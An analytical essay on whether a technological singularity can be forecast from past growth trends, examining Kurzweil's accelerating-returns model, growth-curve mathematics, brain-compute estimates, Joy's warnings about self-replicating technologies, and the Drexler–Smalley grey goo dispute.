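# Can a technological singularity be forecast by extrapolating past trends?

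## What a technological singularity is and which growth curves are said to lead to it

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human affairs beyond recognition. Most people who expect one think that machines more intelligent than people will cause it, and several have predicted its date by extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data into the future. They rely most on Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum of money buys doubles roughly every year and a half.

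Whether such a record can support such a forecast became a public dispute in 2000. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, had just published a book predicting machine intelligence and near-immortality within decades. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil in 1998 and taken home part of the manuscript. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the future it described "a utopia he foresaw", but he thought that future was dangerous. He accepted the trend and expected machines to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day by 2030. He feared that self-replicating robots, organisms and nanomachines would then put the human species at risk. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought both men had misread the evidence. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) granted that Moore's law may inspire awe or terror,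 but he pointed out that it describes hardware, and he saw no sign that software was improving with it.

Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea of a singularity its popular form. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, read the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999 and, according to the magazine-style profile *Kurzweil’s law* (2001), "recharged the long-languishing debate" about machine intelligence. Joy's article came out in *Wired* in April 2000. Lanier's essay appeared on the website Edge that September, according to the partial reprint on Kurzweil's site, Lanier (2001), *Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”*. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil remarked that it was not always clear whether Joy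 had another half to his manifesto, and he accepted one of Lanier's six objections.

Kurzweil (2001) set out the general claim behind his dates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*: evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next. His book *The Singularity Is Near*, published in September 2005, dated the singularity to 2045.

### Three meanings of the word

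Writers have used "singularity" to mean different things. The oldest use is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann and is known only second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial article, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Here the word refers to accelerating change in general, which no single invention causes. Kurzweil's use descends from this one, since he treats the singularity as the late, steep part of an acceleration that began long before computers.

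I. J. Good, a British statistician, described something narrower in 1965, though he did not use the word "singularity". He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument relies on this feedback rather than on a historical growth curve, so it would be no stronger or weaker if progress had been flat for a century.

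Vinge described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science fiction writers who were careful about technical detail had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations led, in the near future, to something they could not describe. He kept Good's mechanism as the cause. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and that such progress without superhuman intelligence would bring a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

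A singularity in one of these senses need not be a singularity in the others. Change can keep accelerating for a long time without any machine that redesigns itself. An intelligence explosion might also stop after a few rounds and leave a world that people can still understand. Forecasters who accept the horizon may predict when the singularity will arrive, but not what comes after it. Kurzweil extends his curves past 2045 and describes life after the singularity, which he can do only if Vinge is wrong that it can't be predicted.

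The word "singularity" is still used ambiguously. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way, while describing one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. That is von Neumann's sense of the word, and it implies neither Good's intelligence explosion nor Vinge's horizon.

### Four growth curves

The word "singularity" also has a mathematical meaning, which gives the debate some of its force. In mathematics, a function has a singularity where it stops giving a finite value. Whether a growth curve has one depends on its shape, and an exponential curve, the kind mentioned most often in this debate, does not.

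The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts growth processes by how the speed at which a quantity A grows depends on how large A already is. The simplest case is exponential growth, in which speed is proportional to size:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

Here A₀ is the starting value and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate never changes, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

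Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a brake to the same equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which gives A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt))

While A is small beside the ceiling K, the subtracted term has little effect and the curve looks exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows as A levels off at the ceiling.

Two other curves outrun the exponential. In double exponential growth the percentage rate itself grows exponentially. Ord derives it, for starting values above 1, from

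dA/dt = A log A, which gives A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

In hyperbolic growth the speed depends on a power of A greater than one, dA/dt = kA^r with r > 1. When r is 2, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

and the bottom of that fraction shrinks to zero at t = 1/(kA₀). At that date, the finite-time singularity, the formula gives infinity.

The four curves in the table below are all set to start at 1 and reach 2 after one period, which could be a year or a decade. The double exponential is a rescaled version of Ord's.

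| Periods elapsed | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Exponential, 2^t | Double exponential, 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic, 2/(2 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8 | 128 | no meaningful value |
| 4 | 14.4 | 16 | 32,768 | no meaningful value |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10^307 | no meaningful value |

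Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. Its first doubling takes one period, its second half a period and its third a quarter. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit within two periods. The doublings of the double exponential also get shorter, taking 1, then 0.58, then 0.42, then 0.32 of a period, but these intervals add up without limit, so the curve is finite at every date. An argument that starts from a list of events coming closer and closer together therefore supports a finite-time singularity only if the intervals shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A short or noisy record may not be enough to tell whether they do.

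Ord gives the general test. If A grows at speed f(A), then each small gain in A takes a time equal to that gain divided by f(A). Add up those times from the starting value all the way to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, the curve has a singularity at t*. For f(A) = kA² the total is 1/(kA₀), the date found above. For kA and A log A the total is infinite, so there is no singularity. But raising the logarithm in A log A to a power even slightly above one makes the total finite again. Ord objects that recent economic models of AI progress allow only powers of A. Among powers, everything faster than exponential ends in a singularity, so choosing such a formula rules out faster-than-exponential growth without one.

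Even if a hyperbola fits the data well, that does not mean anything real will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models thinks so. Some limit whose effect was once too small to notice will slow growth before t*, much as crowding eventually slows a population. Physicists similarly treat singularities in their equations as signs that a model is being used outside the range in which it holds. A hyperbola could still be the best available description of growth over many orders of magnitude, and its t* would then mark a date before which growth must depart from the curve because of something the model leaves out.

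Kurzweil claims that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. This is double exponential growth, so his curve has no mathematical singularity. He concedes that the growth stays finite and says it only looks like a rupture from a limited point of view. He chose 2045 as the year in which, on his projections, machine intelligence would exceed all the human intelligence of 2005 a billionfold, and a different threshold would give a different year. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he described a process in which each generation of minds creates a cleverer one on a shorter time scale, which is faster than exponential. Whether it is hyperbolic depends on how quickly the time scale shrinks, and he gave no figure for that.

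### What a forecast can claim

Extrapolating a growth curve predicts only the future values of whatever the curve measures. In the debate of 2000, forecasters tended to make three claims together: that a trend would continue, that some ability would arrive by a certain date, and that the outcome would be good or bad. Separating these claims makes much of the debate easier to follow.

The claim about the trend, which is the modest one, is that a measured quantity, such as calculations per second per dollar, will keep growing along a given curve until a given year. Later measurements can show whether it is right. Joy, for example, revised a forecast of this kind for an engineering reason. He had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010, but he explains that he changed his mind within the year before he wrote because of progress in molecular electronics, in which single molecules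 serve as circuit elements.

Forecasting an ability from a trend requires a further premise about how much of the measured quantity the ability needs, and whether it needs anything else. Vinge openly relied on such a premise when he based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also showed how weak the premise was by describing a disagreement at a workshop in August 1992. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing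 the larger one about 50. Two people who agreed about the hardware trend could therefore differ by 35 years about the date, even before considering software, which Vinge expected to involve "lots of false starts".

A claim about the outcome also depends on what people will choose to do with the technology, since the same ability can serve different ends. It depends, too, on whether they can control the technology and what they count as a good result, including whether a person whose mind is copied into a computer has survived. Measurements of past computing power don't bear directly on any of this.

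On this scheme, Kurzweil and Joy agree about the trend, largely agree about the abilities and disagree about the outcome. Lanier disagrees with both of them about the abilities. He accepted the hardware trend, granting that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he denied that intelligent machines would come with it. He still expected the century to bring huge and sudden changes, and he feared that the very rich would buy biological advantages that turn them into something like a separate species.

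The optimist and the pessimist disagree less than their tone suggests. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil's odds could still mean a nearly 50 percent chance of not making it through, which is higher than Leslie's minimum.

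## Kurzweil's case that progress accelerates predictably

Kurzweil claims that technological acceleration has a cause, and that a forecaster who understands the cause can extend the trend with some confidence. He opens his 2001 essay by criticizing what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that change will continue at its present pace. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people who judge by the last few years miss the acceleration. He gives the example of a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the pace of progress at the time, but that the pace would rise and the work would take about 25.

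### The argument from evolution

Kurzweil attributes the law of accelerating returns to a feedback process in which each stage builds the tools for the next. In his account, the process began in biology, where DNA let life record the results of its experiments and later experiments went faster. Evolution eventually produced a species that makes tools, and technology continued the process at a higher speed. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design new ones. As evidence that the pace has risen throughout, Kurzweil lists milestones ranging from primitive cells, which took billions of years to develop, to the World Wide Web, which spread in a few years.

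He adds a second feedback. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into improving it, so the growth rate itself grows.

An obvious objection is that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that hardly run out: its own accumulated order, meaning information that fits a purpose, and the variety of its surroundings. He gave the same answer in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) to critics who accused him of unjustified extrapolation. But a chip factory also needs energy and materials, and Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that Kurzweil neglects such constraints and treats the law as "a doctrine of faith". The charge is only partly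 fair to the 2001 essay, because Kurzweil accepts there that matter and energy set an upper limit on computation and estimates that civilisation will not come near it this century.

Kurzweil finds the same pattern outside computing. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes within two years in the 1980s, almost unnoticed. Ten years on, another fourfold rise over two years was obvious to everyone, because this time it added 60 million nodes to the existing 20 million. Critics of the human genome project calculated that it would take thousands of years at its early scanning speeds, but scientists finished the fifteen-year project slightly early.

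### Five hardware technologies

Computing supplies his best data. Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They belong to five technologies:

- electromechanical calculators, of the kind that the US census used in 1890
- relay machines, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
- vacuum-tube computers, one of which CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election
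- transistor computers, which guided the first space launches
- integrated circuits, which began around 1958

Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Computing per dollar began rising decades before they existed, so Kurzweil concluded that it would keep rising after them. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. An essay he reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, explains why a successor tends to be ready in time. As a technology nears its limit, investors look for the next one, which usually has a small market already. Around 1960, when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, transistors were already selling in portable radios.

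This is a good argument that the trend never depended on any particular technology, but a weaker one that a successor will always appear. Four transitions between technologies are a small sample, and a chart of the best machines of each period leaves out the technologies that failed.

*122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update*, a 2021 post on an investor's blog, extends Kurzweil's chart to 2021 and describes how the lead passed from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs) and then to chips made for neural networks. Computing per dollar kept rising, as he had predicted. But all three kinds of chip are silicon integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth technology, so these changes don't yet test whether a sixth can replace it.

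Kurzweil also noticed that his points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth at a constant rate would form a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Yee redrew the chart from Kurzweil's data in *Progress in computational power* and found the same slight upward curve.

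The economist William Nordhaus built his own series, which suggests a different reading. In *The Progress of Computing*, he found relatively small gains in the century before the Second World War, perhaps tenfold in all. Progress sped up sharply around the war, and from 1940 to 2002 computing power grew by close to 50 percent a year, doubling about every 20 months. A single smooth line drawn through a slow period and then a fast one will also curve upward. On Nordhaus's figures, the acceleration came mostly from one break in the 1940s, and a forecaster would have no reason to expect further acceleration after it.

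### The mathematical supplement

The essay includes a short model of the feedback. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the C's are constants. Kurzweil makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, the equation of exponential growth, so V and W both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, which grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows with the total computation that society carries out, N times V:

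dW/dt = C₁C₂N(t)W, with N(t) = N₀e^(nt)

The percentage growth rate of W is C₁C₂N(t), which itself grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil printed raises a constant to the power t and then to the power t again. This gives an exponent in t², which is slower than a double exponential. His equations do imply the faster curve.)

For the twentieth-century data he fitted a true double exponential. With its constants simplified, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

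10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |

The model explains this curve less well than it seems to. If the growth rate is proportional to spending, ten times the spending should make computing power double ten times as often. But the growth rate in the fitted formula rises by only 1.2 percent a year, or 3.4-fold in a century, and spending on computers surely grew far more than that between 1900 and 2000. Extra money must therefore have sped up progress much less than Kurzweil assumed.

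The exponential also depends on how computing power produces knowledge. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to only the square root of computing power, then V eventually grows as the square of time and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil thought his model understated growth. He called his first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. But if each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, the model becomes dV/dt = kV², whose solution is the hyperbola with a finite-time singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects no literal infinity, but his model avoids one only because of an assumption he considered too cautious.

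### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The essay's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil gets there by supposing that the pace doubles every decade. It is then twice the starting pace after ten years and 1,024 times the starting pace after a hundred. The total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. Counting every decade at its closing pace gives

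10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

while counting every decade at its opening pace gives

10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,230 years

If the pace rises smoothly, the correct total lies between them:

∫ 2^(t/10) dt, taken from 0 to 100, = (10 / ln 2) × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years

Kurzweil's other figures fit counting each decade at its closing pace. He told the Nobel laureate that a century of progress would take 25 years. Counted this way, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third the remaining 40. If the pace rose smoothly, a century of progress would take 30 years. At the closing pace, the whole twentieth century is worth just under 20 years of progress. He gives 25 in the 2001 essay and 20 in an essay in his anniversary collection. His statement that the new century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the last follows from any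 of these methods, since ten doublings always multiply the total by 1,024.

An error of about a third hardly matters to a claim this large, but the doubling time does. If the pace doubled every twenty years, a smooth rise would bring only about 900 years of progress in the century. Kurzweil says that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and he supports this with historical judgements, such as that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. He has a measured series for computing, but none for progress in general. By his reckoning, the world should have made a century of progress, at the 2001 pace, between 2001 and 2026, but nobody can check this because there is no unit for measuring overall progress.

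### How much computing equals a brain

To estimate the brain's computing power, Kurzweil multiplies three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil put the capacity of all human brains at 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, allowing for ten billion people. From these figures he concluded that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049, and that one cent would buy the same around 2037 and 2059. All four dates follow from the fitted formula, but he also gave dates that differ from them. The same essay says personal computers will match a brain by around 2020, and in 2008 he gave 2020 for one brain and 2055 for all of them. In every version he adds that the hardware is necessary but not sufficient, because a machine also needs the software of intelligence.

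The year 2045 comes from a similar calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The reconstruction starts from his projection that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and combines it with the world's yearly spending on computation. His 2001 formula reaches 10¹⁷ at the end of 2025, so by 2005 he had pushed his hardware forecast back by at least five years.

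Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had reached a similar forecast by a different method. He estimated how many computer instructions it takes to do the job of a piece of nervous tissue, whereas Kurzweil counted the brain's parts. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) explains that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. He expected them to take longer to become as clever as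 people, and *Rise of the Robots* puts that around 2050.

The step from retina to brain is doubtful. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier started with the same billion operations for the retina but scaled up by number of neurons instead of size, and got 10¹³. As a check, he used Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

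Later writers have not settled how much computing would match the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods of estimating it. Because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, one method calculates the most bits the brain could erase with the energy it uses. Another starts from the amount of communication between the brain's cells. The answer also depends on whether a match means performing the brain's tasks or simulating its biology, which may take far more computing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons in 2024. They needed a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs, and their model still lacked some components of a full emulation.

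Kurzweil has since changed his own estimate. By the time of his 2024 book he had lowered it to about 10¹⁴, Moravec's figure.

### What $1,000 buys

The 2024 book also restates the law, this time mainly for information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. Kurzweil reports that eighteen years after *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation. That works out to a doubling every sixteen months, which is also the figure he gives. Anyone who expected the trend to stop in 2005 would have been badly wrong.

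This growth is also slower than Kurzweil forecast in 2001, when his formula implied a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. He no longer describes an upward curve, either. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, he called the record since 1939 "an absolute straight line". His figures for 1939 and 2023 give an average doubling time of about 19 months, against 16 months since 2005, so growth may have accelerated slightly. They fit Nordhaus's steady exponential much better than they fit a double exponential whose doubling time should by now be under a year.

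Other measurements show slower growth still. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that computing per dollar doubled only every 3.7 years, with no sign of slowing by early 2017. A summary of later hardware data on the Longterm Wiki gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. The 2023 post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, on the forum LessWrong, defends the double exponential against such figures, arguing that a fit to recent years captures only one technology as it matures and misses the jump to the next. From 2023 to 2030, computing would become about 10 times cheaper on an ordinary exponential and about 1,000 times cheaper on the post's curve.

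Kurzweil had predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023. He told Bessemer Venture Partners that the best machine performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 1/150 of his prediction. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of that gap. In another talk he said a newer Nvidia chip performed half a trillion per dollar, which would still be 1/40 of what he predicted.

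The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a calculation. Chips handle numbers at different precisions. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a chip can process many more 8-bit numbers per second. Modern GPUs also have units that only multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Manufacturers sometimes quote a doubled speed for these units, which applies when half the entries in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them. The table uses chip speeds and prices from the LessWrong post and its comments. The prices cover the chip or graphics card alone.

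| Hardware in 2023 and type of calculation | Per second for $1,000 | Share of a brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ | Share of a brain at 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, general arithmetic | 2.2 × 10¹² | 0.01% | 2% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, general arithmetic | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 0.3% | 52% |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit matrices, zeros skipped | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6% | 130% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit matrices | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% | 410% |
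| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit matrices, zeros skipped | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4% | 830% |

The low-precision rows are the fairer test of Kurzweil's forecast, because he assumed that machines would mostly perform simple neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Even the most favorable of these rows reaches only 4 percent of his original figure for the brain. If the amount of computing a dollar buys had kept doubling after 2023, every 2.1 years or every sixteen months, that row would have reached 2 to 4 × 10¹⁵ by 2026, or 11 to 20 percent of a brain. His formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, more than five brains.

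At those two rates, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second between 2029 and 2038, depending on whether the starting point is the most generous row or Kurzweil's own 130 billion per dollar. A delay of 6 to 15 years is modest for a forecast made in 2001. It is also easy to overlook on his chart, because the formula rises 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023 and a hundredfold shortfall takes up only a tenth of that height.

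If the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second, by contrast, $1,000 was enough by 2023 in every row that counts 8-bit calculations, and about $2,000 was enough for general arithmetic on the cheaper card. A reader of the LessWrong post thought 200 calculations per second was far too many for a connection and suggested fewer than 10, which would lower Kurzweil's total to 10¹⁵ or less. Kurzweil's 2023 date holds with the brain estimate he adopted later, but fails by a wide margin with the estimate he used to derive the date. Moravec has the better claim to a successful hardware forecast, because he published both the 10¹⁴ estimate and the 2020s date in 1998.

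## Joy's case that the same trends lead to self-destruction

Bill Joy accepted the hardware trend but drew a darker conclusion from it than Kurzweil did. He knew the trend firsthand because he had helped design three families of microprocessors. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, but the prospect of computers as powerful as the human brain made him wonder whether he was building tools for a technology that would replace humans.

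Joy argued that computing power matters mainly for what it makes possible in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He compared these with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large organisations. Joy thought the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction. Unlike a bomb, the organisms or machines they produced could also copy themselves and keep spreading after their makers had lost control of them.

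The table sets out his premises in order.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing at the pace of Moore's law until about 2030. | Extrapolation of a measured trend |
| Engineered organisms, molecular machines and intelligent robots become practical, most of them by 2020 or 2030. | Technical forecast without a measured trend of its own |
| These products can copy themselves outside human control. | Claim about physics and biology |
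| Small groups can then cause harm that once took a state, and sooner or later one of them will, by malice or by accident. | Technical forecast joined to a claim about human behaviour |
| Defences will come too late or will be as dangerous as the attack. | Technical judgement |
| People can agree to give up the most dangerous research and can check that others have done so. | Claim about human behaviour |

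Joy concluded that society should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He called this relinquishment.

Moore's law directly supports only the top row of the table. Joy linked that row to nanotechnology through molecular electronics. Physicists had persuaded him around 1990 that nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular circuits were now practical. Joy expected these circuits to become enormously lucrative within the decade and to draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to machines that build things molecule by molecule was "quite likely within the next 20 years". Computing kept improving, but on silicon chips rather than the molecular circuits that Joy expected to sustain the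 trend and lead to the dangerous machines.

Joy thought robots could displace people even if nobody wished to do harm. He quoted the roboticist Moravec, who wrote that northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas. Moravec expected robotic industries in a free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, though he thought governments might prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots' output. Joy also saw some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who thought people might come to depend on machines so much that they could no longer switch them off. Both arguments are about what would follow if superior machines existed, so a computing trend can't confirm either of them.

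### Whether nanomachines can copy themselves

Joy took his most extreme scenario from K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized nanotechnology. Drexler imagined assemblers, devices that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

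Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, denied that such machines were possible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he answered "never" to the question of how soon they would arrive. He reasoned that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a machine that places an atom would also have to control its neighbours, with a separate manipulator for each. Manipulators are themselves made of atoms, and too few of them would fit into a space about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom would often bond to the manipulator and not come off.

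Drexler answered in an exchange of letters in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* (introduced by Baum, *Nanotechnology*, 2003). He denied that he had ever proposed such fingers. Enzymes assemble molecules without them, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing needs to hold each atom separately.

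Smalley then changed his objection. He argued that an assembler that works like an enzyme needs water, so it can't make steel, silicon or anything else that chemists can't make in water. If it works without water, he said, it needs a kind of chemistry that chemists have failed to find for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together in the right orientation and keep unwanted ones apart. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work.

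Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes show that precise assembly does not require control of every atom. Smalley's later objection is more limited and harder to dismiss. He left open the possibility that some assembler might exist but asked for evidence that the method works for more than a few reactions, and Drexler could offer only theory and simulations. Even if assemblers are possible in principle, Joy's forecast required them within about twenty years, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself in the wild.

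Suppose that someone did build one. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out how fast it could spread in Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of the biosphere. If nothing slows the replicators, their total mass grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ)

M₀ is the mass of the first replicator, which Freitas put at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and τ is the time it takes to replicate. The carbon in all living things would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The time needed to reach that mass is

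t = τ × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76τ

Freitas considered 100 seconds a reasonable value for τ. At that value, a single replicator would consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

He then added limits that the formula leaves out. Replicators carried by the wind at ten metres per second would need more than three weeks to reach the far side of the Earth, unless someone released them in many places at once. A shortage of sulphur could make each replication take up to 41 times as long. Waste heat imposes the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that the chemistry would release about 100 million joules per kilogram, and calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish. A rough check supports this. Making 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines would release 1.2 × 10²³ joules, which over 20 months is about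 4.5 watts per square metre of the planet, similar to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

The simple exponential therefore gives a time almost 7,000 times too short for replicators designed to stay inconspicuous. Faster ones would run hotter, so monitors could detect them sooner. Freitas also thought that machines able to digest every kind of living matter would have to be designed deliberately over a long time, which makes Joy's laboratory accident unlikely. But 20 months is enough time only if someone is watching and has a defence ready. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* argued that nanotechnology would first yield better conventional weapons and cheaper nuclear ones, so even if grey goo spread slowly, the development leading up to it would not be safe.

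By 2004 Drexler himself had given up the idea that useful nanotechnology needs free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix published a paper on "safe exponential manufacturing", which Drexler (2004) summarised in *You have been 'grey gooed'* as showing that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture with molecules. Factories could still make parts for more factories, but no stage would require a swarm of independent machines. Drexler still believed that runaway replicators were physically possible. His revision weakens the fear of an accident, because engineers would have no reason to build the dangerous machine on the way to a useful one, but it gives no protection against someone who builds it on purpose.

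### What a small group can do

Living organisms already copy themselves, so Joy's fear of engineered disease doesn't depend on the dispute about assemblers. Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about this danger in *Promise and Peril*. He expected routine biotechnology laboratories to gain the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such things impossible.

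Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Simple arithmetic explains why Joy was so concerned about individuals. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is then 63 percent. If only a hundred people have the means, the chance is one in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, but they show that the danger can grow enormously as more people gain the means, even if human nature stays the same.

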